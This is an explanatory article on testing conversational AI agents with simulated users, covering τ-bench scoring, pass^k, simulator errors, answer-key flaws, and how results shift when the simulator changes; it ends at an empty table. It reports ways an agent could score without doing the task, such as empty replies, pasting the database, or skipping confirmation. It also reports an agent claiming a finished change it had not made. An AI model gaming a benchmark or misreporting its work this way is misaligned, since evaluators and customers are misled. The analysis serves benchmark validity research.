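# Simulated Users in Agent Evaluation: When Agreement Across Simulators Can Replace Human Checks

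## What is a simulated user, and how is an agent tested against one?

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in a conversation with an AI agent, so that developers can test the agent without recruiting people. The agent is another language model, connected to tools such as an order database, that talks with a customer and acts on the customer's behalf. In a typical test, the simulated user asks for a refund or a flight change, the two models exchange messages until the request is settled, and a program then checks what the agent did. This is now the usual way to evaluate agents that talk to people, although studies with human participants have found that simulated users behave differently from people.

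*T1-Bench* (2026), a test of service agents in several domains, puts the idea into one line. At turn *i* the simulated user produces the utterance

u_i = π_u(Φ_u, g_i, h_<i)

Here π_u is the language model, Φ_u is a standing policy on how to behave (write short, natural sentences and don't sound like an assistant), g_i is the goal, and h_<i is the conversation so far. The model receives no other input, so if the text doesn't mention that the customer is in a hurry or has been overcharged before, the simulator can rely only on its training.

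### One return, from request to reward

Many later tests extend or imitate *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that deploys customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an invented online shop and 50 for an invented airline. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders.

Each task has an instruction for the simulated user and an answer key, and the agent sees neither. The answer key lists the database changes a correct agent would make and any facts it must tell the customer. In one retail task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, postcode 80217, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. Her character in the instruction is in debt, sad and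 very brief.

The agent instead starts with a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The policy requires it to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. It may carry out one return or one exchange per delivered order. Before making any change, it must list the details and get an explicit yes.

A conversation that earns the reward would go roughly like this. The simulated user opens with the request. The agent asks for an email address, but the instruction contains none, so the simulated user offers the name and postcode. (In a transcript of another task, the simulated user made up an email address from the customer's user ID, and the lookup failed.) The agent finds the account, reads the order and looks up the prices of cheaper beds and chairs. The simulated user sees only the messages, not these tool calls.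 The agent then explains that it can do either the return or the exchange, but not both, and gives the two sums, $54.04 (the price of the bottle) and $41.64 (evidently the saving from the exchange). The simulated user follows its instruction and picks the return. The agent lists the details, gets confirmation and calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and a credit card on file. The simulated user has nothing left to ask for, so it writes a stop signal, a fixed string that ends the episode.

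Now the program computes the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". A refund to the wrong card scores 0, and so does a correct return if the agent never mentions $41.64. Tone and length don't affect the score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could violate the policy by making the return without asking for confirmation and still score 1.

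This scoring works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome, which is why Mei Davis's preferences are so complete. If her instruction had left the choice open, the simulator might have chosen the return in one run and the exchange in the next, and the answer key would have been wrong for one of them. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a trial agent on each instruction, read the conversation, filled any gap they found in the instruction, and ran it again. They ran more than 40 trials for each retail task.

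### Playing the customer, rating the agent, running the shop

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and ordinary code scores the agent. Other tests also use a language model for scoring, called a judge model, which reads the finished conversation. The same model can do both jobs, but each job can go wrong in a different way. A poor simulator takes the conversation somewhere a real customer wouldn't, so the agent faces the wrong test, while a poor judge misjudges a conversation that may have been perfectly realistic. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, separates the two jobs when it compares simulators by using three models in turn as the customer and keeping Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

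Even in τ-bench, the simulator can affect the grading. The program checks the database when the simulator sends its stop signal, so a simulator that ends the conversation before the agent has made its change can cause a run that would have succeeded to fail.

The simulated user is also distinct from a simulated environment, meaning the shop, phone or website on which the agent acts. Mei Davis's order is stored in a data file, and the return tool is a Python function that does the same thing every time. In ToolEmu, an earlier safety test that Yao and colleagues contrast with their own, a language model instead generates the tools' output, and the user only gives one complete instruction at the start. Evidence that a simulated customer is realistic therefore doesn't show whether a simulated database is, and vice versa.

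### Passing once and passing every time

The simulator writes new messages on each run, so one task produces many different conversations. Yao and colleagues use this variation to measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of a task, averaged over tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding on each trial has a 0.8^4, or about 41%, chance of succeeding in all four of four trials. The older metric pass@k requires only one success in k trials, so the same agent scores 99.8%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run unit tests and keep the one solution that works, but pass^k is more useful to a shop that serves each customer once.

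To estimate it, the tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and computes the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With six successes in eight trials and k = 4, that gives 15/70, or 21%. (Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, and this shortcut overestimates on average.)

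The 41% assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. If the agent instead always solved four-fifths of the tasks and never solved the rest, its average and its pass^4 would both be 80%. Real agents fall between these two cases. In the 2024 experiments, gpt-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on a single trial and just under 25% on all eight trials. If it had had a 61% chance of solving each task on every trial, the second figure would have been about 2%, so much of the failure must have come from particular tasks that gpt-4o repeatedly got wrong.

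### Before language models, and why anyone simulates

Simulated users are older than language models. Researchers on task-oriented dialogue (systems that book a table or find a train) wrote simulators with explicit rules. Some of these simulators followed an agenda of things the user still had to say, and Schatzmann and colleagues were evaluating this kind in 2007. Statistical versions learned from recorded dialogues which kind of reply tends to follow which kind of question. By 2013, Pietquin and Hastie had surveyed the metrics for judging such simulators. The alternatives were fixed collections of recorded conversations, which cannot respond when a new system asks something unexpected, and crowdsourced tests with real people. With a language model, a paragraph describing the user can replace hand-written rules for what the user might say. *ARGUS* (2026) brings back the agenda, building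 its language-model simulator around one.

The advantages of simulated users are mostly practical. With gpt-4 as the customer, Yao and colleagues paid $0.23 per retail task for the simulator and $0.38 for the agent. A year later, with gpt-4.1 as both customer and agent, the successor benchmark τ²-bench cost about $0.06 per task for the simulator and $0.09 for the agent, or roughly $40 for one pass through all its tasks. Speed and repetition matter as much as price. Forty trials of 115 retail tasks make 4,600 conversations, which a computer can run in parallel. Every trial of a task starts from the same request and the same database, whereas a human volunteer repeating a task would remember the earlier attempt.

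### When the user has to do something too

Mei Davis only talks, but a customer whose phone has lost its signal has to press buttons that the agent can't press for her. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the simulated user its own tools. In its new telecom domain, the agent can read and change the phone company's records, while the simulated user has 30 functions that read or change a mock phone. The agent and the simulated user take turns acting on a shared world that each sees only in part, a setup formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process.

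In one of their tasks, code switches the phone to airplane mode and unseats the SIM card before the conversation begins. The simulator's instruction includes only the symptom, "No Service", and the customer's name and number. When the agent asks about the phone's status, the simulator calls a function, reads that airplane mode is on, and reports this. The agent asks the simulator to turn it off, and it does, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that it is invalid, and has the simulator take it out and put it back. The status bar now shows a signal, and the simulator ends the conversation. A final check tests whether the mock phone has service, and in the telecom domain checks of this kind determine the whole reward.

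Under its standing prompt, the simulator may use a tool only when the agent asks, must do one thing at a time, and must not invent results. It can finish with one of three signals, which indicate that the goal was achieved, that the user is being transferred to another agent, or that the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue. Barres and colleagues combined small faults like these two to generate 2,285 tasks, then kept a balanced sample of 114. Some tasks add a persona, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling.

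The phone helps keep the simulator's answers accurate, because the simulator can look up the signal strength instead of making it up. Two annotators read each conversation in a sample and found simulator errors in 16% of those from the telecom domain, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline. The difference is large, but the domains also differ in their tasks, so the phone may not account for all of it. Errors serious enough to make the task impossible appeared in three of 50 telecom conversations and six of 50 retail conversations, which is too few to support a comparison.

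To measure how much harder the user makes the task, Barres and colleagues also tested the agent without a user, giving it the phone's tools as well as its own. Adding the user back lowered single-trial success by 18% for gpt-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, so a good part of the difficulty lay in getting the user to do the right thing.

### Which version, and which simulator, in late 2026

The maintained version of the benchmark is now τ³-bench, which Sierra dates to 18 March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes a banking domain with 698 internal documents, a voice mode in which the simulated caller interrupts and background noise garbles the words, and corrections to the older tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set, including incorrect answer keys. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), a copy packaged for other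 test systems, lists 375 tasks in four domains. The newest benchmark in the family is Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, in which one agent must build a customer-service agent that is then tested with simulated customers. Its paper, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), lists the customers' "simplified conversational behavior" as one of its limitations.

There is no standard simulator. The 2024 paper used gpt-4-0613, and a copy of its code repository, *tau bench*, defaults to gpt-4o. Barres and colleagues used gpt-4.1. Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench doesn't name a model for the customer. *ARGUS* (October 2026) runs τ³-bench tasks with the τ²-bench simulator as its baseline, while *Rufus-Air* (September 2026) reports its main τ²-bench results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the customer. The choice also varies outside this family of benchmarks. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a test of long-running agents, uses DeepSeek-V3.2, and *SWE-INTERACT*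 (2026), where the simulated user is a programmer's client, tries both GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7. A τ²-bench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model simulated the customer.

### Comparing two orderings of agents

Developers often care less about an agent's exact score than about which agent is better. To check whether two tests agree on that, researchers compare how the tests rank the same agents, usually with Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ (unrelated to the benchmark). Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

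Take four agents and some invented success rates.

| Agent | Success with people | Rank | Success with simulator | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 88% | 1 |
| B | 62% | 2 | 70% | 3 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 71% | 2 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 55% | 4 |

Spearman's ρ looks at how far each agent has moved. B and C have each moved one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and with n agents and no ties the formula is

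ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Kendall's τ compares the agents in pairs. Four agents make six pairs; the two tests agree on five and disagree on one, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ and ρ differ more when one agent moves a long way in the ranking. If the simulator put A last and left B, C and D in order, three pairs would agree and three would not, so τ would be 0. ρ would be lower, at −0.2, because it squares the rank differences, which gives A's large drop more weight.

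Neither number reflects the size of the gaps between agents. B and C are two points apart with people, which could easily be noise, but ρ would still be 0.8 if they were 15 points apart and the simulator had reversed a real difference. The numbers also don't reflect that every agent in the table scores 8 to 15 points higher with the simulator than with people. With only four agents, a simulator that ranked them at random would do this well one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders give a ρ of at least 0.8.

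## What has an agent shown when it succeeds with a simulated user?

An agent that earns the reward has shown that it can handle one simulator's behaviour on one set of tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran τ-bench with 451 people in the customer's role. Their paper, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, divides a simulator's behaviour into three parts: when it gives the agent information, how it responds to the agent's errors, and when it treats the task as done.

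Barres and colleagues wrote these choices down for the τ²-bench task with the dead phone. In their standing prompt, they instruct the simulator to hold back each piece of information until the agent asks for it. If a suggestion doesn't work at first, the task's own instruction is for the customer to express mild frustration but keep following the agent's guidance. The customer considers the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal. A pass therefore means that the agent can find two faults with help from a customer who reads out the phone's status correctly, stays cooperative after a failed attempt and checks the status bar before leaving. The task doesn't test how the agent handles a customer who hangs up after the first failed fix, or who insists that the SIM card is fine without looking.

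### From one simulator to real customers

People who quote a benchmark score usually have a broader claim in mind, and each broader claim adds an assumption.

| Claim | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeded with this simulator on these tasks | The simulator followed its instructions, and the answer key is correct |
| It would succeed with another simulator | Its success didn't depend on the habits of one model or prompt |
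| It would succeed with people playing the same customers | People who read the same instructions don't do things that the simulators never do and that the agent can't handle |
| It would succeed with people who have a real need | People treat their own problems much as they treat a problem on an instruction sheet, and they bring similar problems |

The last assumption is easy to overlook when a study uses human participants. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from pursuing a genuine need, but they didn't measure the difference. Their participants read the task instruction, and a judge model screened out conversations in which they played the role badly, for instance by inventing facts. A real customer has no instruction. Someone returning her own air purifier may not remember which order it came in, or may not have decided what she would accept instead of a refund,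 and she loses money if the agent gets it wrong. That could make her more patient than a paid participant, or much less patient.

### When the simulator makes the mistake

Even the narrowest claim in the table depends on the simulator having worked correctly. In the audit by Barres and colleagues, annotators checked every simulator turn against the standing guidelines and the task's instruction. They also checked whether the simulator used its tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. Many of the errors they found were procedural, such as sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, and the agent could usually continue despite these.

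In the retail and airline tasks, the simulator errors that decided the outcome were mostly ending the conversation too early or forgetting a condition in the instructions. In one retail conversation, the simulator confirmed an order change and sent the stop signal in the same message, so the agent never got to make the change. In an airline conversation, the simulator was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable. Instead, it told the agent to look for other flights, and an agent that does what this customer asks will fail the task.

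Besides the six retail conversations in 50 already mentioned, such errors made the task impossible in 13 of 100 airline ones. If those rates hold in general, a perfect agent would score about 88% on retail and 87% on airline. The gpt-4.1 agent scored 74% on retail, which is about 84% of what the simulator allowed it to win. (With only 50 conversations, the 12% error rate is itself uncertain. A 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 24%.)

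The effect on pass^k can be much larger. If simulator errors caused a random 12% of trials to fail, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be only 0.88^8, or 36%, and the agent would look unreliable because of the simulator's mistakes. If the errors instead caused the same 12% of tasks to fail on every trial, its pass^8 would be 88%. Barres and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which makes output less random, so their results are probably closer to the second case.

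The audit labels a simulator error critical if it prevents the agent from completing the task, and benign otherwise. If the simulator reveals an order number before the agent asks for it, the error therefore counts as benign, even if the agent would have failed without the hint. The 12% estimates how many passes may have been lost to simulator errors, but there is no matching estimate of how many passes depended on them. The errors also may not affect all agents equally. An agent that asks for confirmation more often probably gives the simulator more chances to leave early.

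### When the answer key is at fault

Even if a simulator never made a mistake, the reward could still be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks, including the original τ-bench, against two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the benchmark gives a positive mark if and only if the agent has solved the task.

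τ-bench has trouble with both. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is the unchanged one, so an agent that returns empty messages passes all of these tasks. That gives it 38% on the airline set, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The impossible tasks do measure something, since the GPT-4o agent can only have ended up below 38% by failing some of them. But a pass on one of them doesn't distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket and explained the rule from one that crashed.

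In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the program checks for text copied straight from the database. An agent that pasted the entire database into the chat would also pass these tasks.

The telecom tasks in τ²-bench are better protected against agents that pass by doing nothing. When Barres and colleagues generate a task, a program confirms that the final check fails until every repair step is done. Zhu and colleagues examined the original shop and airline tasks, some of which Sierra has since corrected, so the 38-point figure would need a recount before anyone subtracts it from a recent score.

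### When the customer disagrees with the reward

Even when the simulator works as intended and the answer key is right, "success" can mean that the agent earned the reward, that the customer believes the task is done, or that the customer is satisfied.

A customer can be satisfied with an agent that has failed the task. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an audit of simulator-based testing by Amazon researchers, includes a conversation in which a customer called Yusuf Rossi asks the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, size S, v-neck and polyester. The agent reports that it has completed both modifications, and he leaves content. Human raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but the reward was 0 because the agent had missed a pending order. An agent can also earn the reward by correctly refusing to refund a non-refundable ticket, even though the customer leaves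 without what he came for.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often people and the reward disagreed across 495 conversations, three for each of 165 tasks. After each conversation, the participant said whether the agent had completed the task, choosing from these answers: yes, fully (exceeding expectations); partially; no, because the task failed; or no, because of a policy that the agent clearly explained. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations with reward 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with reward 1.

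The agent earned the reward in 63.6% of its conversations with people, so these percentages correspond to about 127 of the 180 conversations with a reward of 0 and 104 of the 315 with a reward of 1. The reward and the participant's verdict therefore differed in about 47% of all conversations. If "successful" means the same thing in both figures, participants reported success about as often when the reward was 0 (71%) as when it was 1 (67%).

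Zhou and colleagues summarise the relationship with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect):

V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here n is the number of conversations and m is the smaller of the two variables' category counts, which is 2 because the reward is either 0 or 1. The χ² statistic measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the variables were independent. They report V = 0.168 and call the reward largely orthogonal to the quality people perceive.

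"Orthogonal" is a little too strong. A V of 0.168 with 495 conversations implies a χ² of about 14. With three categories of answer, chance would produce a value that high about once in a thousand times if the conversations were independent, though conversations about the same task are not quite independent. Some of the association probably comes from refusals. When participants chose the answer about a clearly explained policy, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases, compared with 63.6% overall. In those conversations, participants may well have recognized that the agent correctly refused, and their answers may differ from the program's score only because the program counts a correct refusal as success.

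Refusals could also explain much of the 33%. The percentages from Zhu and colleagues imply that about 26 of the 165 tasks were impossible, which corresponds to 78 conversations. If the agent refused correctly in all 78, and if the 33% counts a policy refusal as unsuccessful, these would make up 78 of the 104 conversations that earned the reward without meeting the participant's idea of success. That is an upper limit, since the agent surely got some wrong.

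The 70.6% is harder to explain. Some participants must have been mistaken. The interface showed them some of the agent's tool calls, but they couldn't inspect the database or the answer key, so a person in Yusuf Rossi's position couldn't notice that the agent had skipped an order. In other conversations, the answer key may have been too strict, because an exact match rejects a second resolution that a reasonable customer would accept. A participant may also have departed from the instruction, for example by accepting a different flight, so the agent did what the person asked but still produced the wrong database. Telling these cases apart would require reading each conversation alongside the database.

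Zhou and colleagues point out that known task errors affect the exact scores, although people and simulators faced the same tasks. Using the same tasks helps when comparing the success rates that people and simulators produce, but not when testing whether the reward matches people's judgements, because a wrong answer key changes the reward without changing the judgements. The 70.6% is therefore good evidence that the reward and people's judgements differ, but it gives little reason to believe one over the other.

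### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Satisfaction matches the reward even less closely. Bodhwani and colleagues took 150 conversations from the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench and had three people rate each one from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. They counted a conversation as satisfied if its average rating was at least 5. Forty conversations met that threshold, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%).

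The raters' satisfaction did not indicate whether the agent had done the job. The agent failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that satisfied the raters (57.5%) and in 86 of all 150 (57.3%), so 40 conversations picked at random would be expected to include about 23 failures too. The same 57.5% would have made satisfaction a useful sign of success if the agent had failed in 90% of all conversations, and a sign of trouble if it had failed in 20%.

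The base rate also limits how far the 57.5% applies to real shops. Bodhwani and colleagues chose the sample to include many failures, and it contains conversations with agents they had deliberately weakened, for example by cutting them off after six steps. In a larger set with the natural mix of tasks, 40.2% of conversations failed.

With only forty conversations, the 95% interval around the 57.5% is wide, running from about 42% to 71%. The full sample of 150 conversations gives firmer evidence, with a Spearman's ρ of −0.147 between satisfaction and success. A randomly chosen successful conversation would have a higher satisfaction rating than a randomly chosen failed one 44% of the time (counting ties as half), slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Careless rating doesn't explain this, because the three raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect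 agreement and 0 is chance. The agent had also failed in 63% of the conversations that the raters scored highly for how helpful it seemed.

Still, the study's design partly created this gap. The raters weren't the customers, and they read only the visible messages, so they had little evidence about whether the agent had completed the task. They were also asked to set that question aside and rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". The agent that stopped after six steps never completed a task, yet it averaged 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating of any hobbled version. A stranger reading the transcript may find it polite and helpful up to the point where it ends, but a customer still waiting for a refund would probably disagree.

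A judge model that rated how the chat felt from the visible messages alone separated success from failure no better than chance. A judge did much better when it was also given the goal and the agent's tool calls and was told to score policy and task resolution first. In the larger set, the agent had failed in 20.0% of the conversations that this second judge accepted, about half the overall failure rate of 40.2%. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than the judge's capability. That is plausible, but the two judges also had different instructions, which could explain some or all of the difference.

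Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar pattern in SimulatorArena, a collection of maths-tutoring conversations with human ratings. In one conversation, a student has to work out how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly finds 30 passes per player, then gives the total as 165 instead of 330 and congratulates the student, who gives it 10 out of 10. Of the 31 conversations rated at least 8, 12 ended in a wrong answer. The researchers test this share, 38.7%, against a limit of 20% that they consider tolerable. The result shows that a high rating is a poor guarantee of a correct answer. To find out whether the ratings carried any information about correctness, one would again need the share of wrong answers among all the graded conversations.

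### What a human check has to specify

"We checked it with people" can describe different experiments. A developer can replace the simulator with people and keep the same reward, which tests whether the simulator was a fair substitute for a customer. Or the developer can ask the people whether the agent completed their task or how they felt about it, but either question changes the measure as well as the user.

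Suppose an agent earns the reward in 75% of simulated conversations, but only 60% of the people in a trial say they are satisfied. The 15-point gap might arise because people behave differently from the simulator, or because the reward checks whether the database is correct, not whether the user is satisfied. If the developer also computes the reward for the human conversations and gets 75% again, the simulator's success rate was about right and the gap comes from measuring satisfaction instead of reward. If the success rate falls to 60%, the simulated users were too easy for the agent to handle.

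Matching totals can be just as misleading. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent earned the reward in 64% of conversations, and the counts above imply that participants judged about 68% successful. The reward and the participants disagreed about nearly half of the conversations, but someone who saw only the totals would think the reward could stand in for human judgement. To find out whether refunds reach the right card, a shop needs to have people use the agent and then check the database. To find out how many customers will call back because they think nothing has happened, it has to ask the customers.

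## How much does the result change when the simulator is changed?

Changing the simulator can change an agent's success rate by ten percentage points or more. A clearly better agent usually stays ahead of a clearly worse one, but agents with similar scores can switch order. Some conclusions about rule-following no longer held when researchers changed the simulated customer.

### How to run a swap

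A developer replaces only the simulated user and keeps the agents, tasks, tools, starting database, scoring program and any judge model the same. The replacement can be a newer model from the same company, a model from another company, or the same model with a different prompt. If the developer changes the model and the prompt together, they can't tell which one affected the result.

Each simulator needs several runs, because results vary even when nothing has changed. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 97 banking tasks in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*. When they repeated one condition with the same simulator, the success rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%. If the success rate differs by three points after a simulator swap on a test of this size, the swap may not be the cause.

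Because both simulators use the same tasks, the developer can compare the results task by task. Suppose an agent attempts 115 tasks once with each simulator. With the new simulator, it fails 12 tasks that it passed with the old one and passes 4 that it had failed, so its success rate drops by 7 percentage points. If changing the simulator made no real difference, each of those 16 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time (an exact McNemar test). A 7-point drop could therefore be noise if it comes from one run with each simulator.

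The developer should then compare success rates, rankings and the direction of effects separately. To see why, write agent *a*'s success rate with simulator *u* as

s(a, u) = α_a + β_u + γ_au

Here α_a is the agent's average success rate, β_u is how much easier or harder the simulator makes the test for all agents, and γ_au is whatever is particular to that pairing. The gap between agents A and B with simulator *u* is

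s(A, u) − s(B, u) = (α_A − α_B) + (γ_Au − γ_Bu)

β_u cancels out. A more difficult customer can therefore lower every success rate without changing the ranking, which changes only if the γ terms outweigh the gap between the agents. The same reasoning applies to the effect of a design change, such as giving the agent a new set of instructions, if A and B are the agent with and without the change.

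### Four customers for one agent

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed the simulator on all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and used four different models as the customer, with three runs each.

| Simulated user | Mean success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
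| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The lowest and highest rates, both from Anthropic simulators, are 8.9 points apart. Switching the simulator from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 changed the result by less than a point, so two simulators from the same company don't necessarily give closer results than two from different companies.

With three runs per simulator, the standard error of the 8.9-point gap is about 2.8 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between two given simulators about 3% of the time. However, this is the largest gap among six pairs, and chance would produce at least one that large more than 3% of the time, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker.

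Seshadri and colleagues can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable simulator or was trained on the benchmark's tasks. Greater capability alone could explain the gap. In the τ²-bench audit described earlier, simulator errors made about 12% of retail conversations impossible to win, so a simulator that avoided most of these errors could raise success by nine points. Alternatively, a simulator that had memorized the tasks might supply a helpful detail at the right moment, which would also raise the score but make the simulated customer less realistic.

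Seshadri and colleagues also suggest that results may be more stable when the agent and the customer are similar models, because the GPT-4o pair had the smallest standard deviation, but three runs are too few to show this. If GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 were equally variable, their standard deviations would still differ this much nearly a quarter of the time.

The experiment tested only one agent, so it can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 makes the tasks easier for every agent or for GPT-4o in particular. It also can't show whether the swap would change how agents rank.

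### The same model with a different prompt

Because the simulated customers were more polite than the study's human participants, Seshadri and colleagues tried telling the simulator to use words like "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice per conversation. GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent. The test used 18 tasks. To choose them, the researchers had run each task five times, grouped the tasks by number of passes, from zero to five, and taken three from each group.

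With the new instruction, success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations out of 90, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group. Many tasks would have moved even if the prompt had stayed the same. Seshadri and colleagues don't report a second set of runs with the old prompt, but a task that the agent passes 60% of the time has only a 25% chance of producing the same number of passes in two sets of five runs. If each task's true success rate were the one measured in the first five runs, we would expect seven or eight of the 18 to change groups without any change of prompt. Limiting politeness may therefore explain only three or four of the moves.

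They also gave the simulated customer a typical first name and home city from India, Kenya or Nigeria, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. Over five runs, success averaged 55.6% for India, 51.1% for Kenya and 47.8% for Nigeria, with standard deviations between 4.4 and 6.5 points. The researchers found no obvious stereotyped language or cultural references in the conversations.

Adding a nationality to the prompt didn't reliably make the simulator a better substitute for people from that country. The measure was calibration error, which is the average gap between an agent's success rates with simulated and human users, taken over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria (up 0.5). Some of these changes are probably noise too, since the error relies on the same unstable difficulty groups.

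Bodhwani and colleagues changed the prompt much more in *GAUGE*, their audit of simulator-based testing. They kept the facts of each request the same but wrote six characters, including an impatient and rude customer, a distracted one who gives slightly wrong answers, and a skeptical negotiator who looks for loopholes. Across 12 configurations of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average retail reward was 0.47 with the standard customer and 0.27 with the six characters.

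The 12 configurations ranked similarly with both kinds of customer (Spearman's ρ = 0.83), mostly because the researchers had deliberately broken four of them. If those four scored zero with both kinds of customer, ρ would average about 0.70 even if the other eight were in random order. On the same assumption, the reported 0.83 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.44 among the eight working configurations. These differ only in settings such as temperature and reply length, so their actual performance may have differed little.

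### Twenty-five agents and a second simulator

GAUGE's main comparison covers a much wider range of ability. Its 25 agents were built from 13 models by six providers, with most of the models run at two temperatures. The simulated customer was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several of the agents were also Claude models, which might have given those agents an advantage. To check, Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the customer with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ran all 25 agents again on 114 tasks each.

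They report a ρ of 0.94 with the first simulator and 0.93 with the second, and conclude that the ranking of the agents was preserved. But the 0.94 measures how well a judge model's scores match the reward, and the 0.93 appears to measure the same thing in the new conversations. Neither number compares the agents' ranking under Sonnet 4.5 with their ranking under GPT-5.4.

The judge's scores can correlate highly with the rewards under both simulators even if the agents' rankings differ. Suppose one agent does well with Sonnet 4.5 as its customer but badly with GPT-5.4. Its reward falls and the judge scores the failed conversations lower too, so ρ stays high even though the agent has dropped ten places. The correlation of 0.93 is good evidence that the judge can still recognise success when the customer changes. A direct test of whether the rankings hold would correlate the 25 rewards obtained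 with one simulator with the 25 obtained with the other, which Bodhwani and colleagues don't report.

In a separate experiment with the 12 configurations of one agent and the six characters, the average reward was 0.32 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 0.21 with GPT-5.4, over 216 conversations each. The four broken configurations almost never succeeded with any customer, so the gap among the working ones was probably closer to 0.16 than 0.11.

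The swap also changed how well the judge's approval predicted success. With Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, 68% of all conversations failed, compared with 43.6% of those the judge rated satisfactory. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 79% and 66.7%. The failure rate among approved conversations was therefore about a third lower than the overall rate with Sonnet 4.5, but only about a sixth lower with GPT-5.4.

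None of these conversations involved a human customer. A program computes the reward from a simulated conversation, and the judge assesses that same conversation, so the close match between the reward and the judge's assessment is not evidence about which agents would do best with people.

### Agents with nearly equal scores

Despite the high correlations, the judge and the rewards also often disagree about which of two similar agents is better. Bodhwani and colleagues compared every pair among the 25 agents, leaving out two exact ties. The judge preferred the agent with the lower reward in only two of the 211 pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.1 (0.9%), but in 27 of the 87 pairs with closer rewards (31%). The 95% interval for the closer pairs, allowing for related agents, is 11.6% to 50%.

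Some of those 27 preferences may not be mistakes. Most agents' rewards have a standard error of about 0.03 or 0.04, so the difference between two agents' rewards has a standard error of roughly 0.05. When two rewards are 0.05 apart, they could easily put the agents in the wrong order. Bodhwani and colleagues respond that their five scoring signals disagreed with the reward on different pairs, and that all five disagreed with it on only four pairs. This makes it unlikely that errors in the reward explain all the disagreements, but the same pattern would be expected if many of the agents were about equally good and each signal was close to guessing.

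Changing the simulator didn't solve the problem. Among the 11 best agents, the correlation between judge and reward was 0.25 to 0.51 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, depending on the judge, and 0.51 with GPT-5.4. Averaging four judges left the error rate on close pairs at 31%. It fell to 14.8% only when the judge could decline to choose between agents whose scores were too close, which left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

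### When the simulated workplace changes

A direct comparison of rankings is available for simulated environments, where a language model generates the tools' responses instead of playing the customer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, tested eight agents on 382 professional tasks, such as emergency triage and customs processing, with three different models simulating the workplace. They report these completion rates:

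| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as environment | Qwen 3.5 Plus as environment | GPT-5.2 as environment |
|---|---|---|---|
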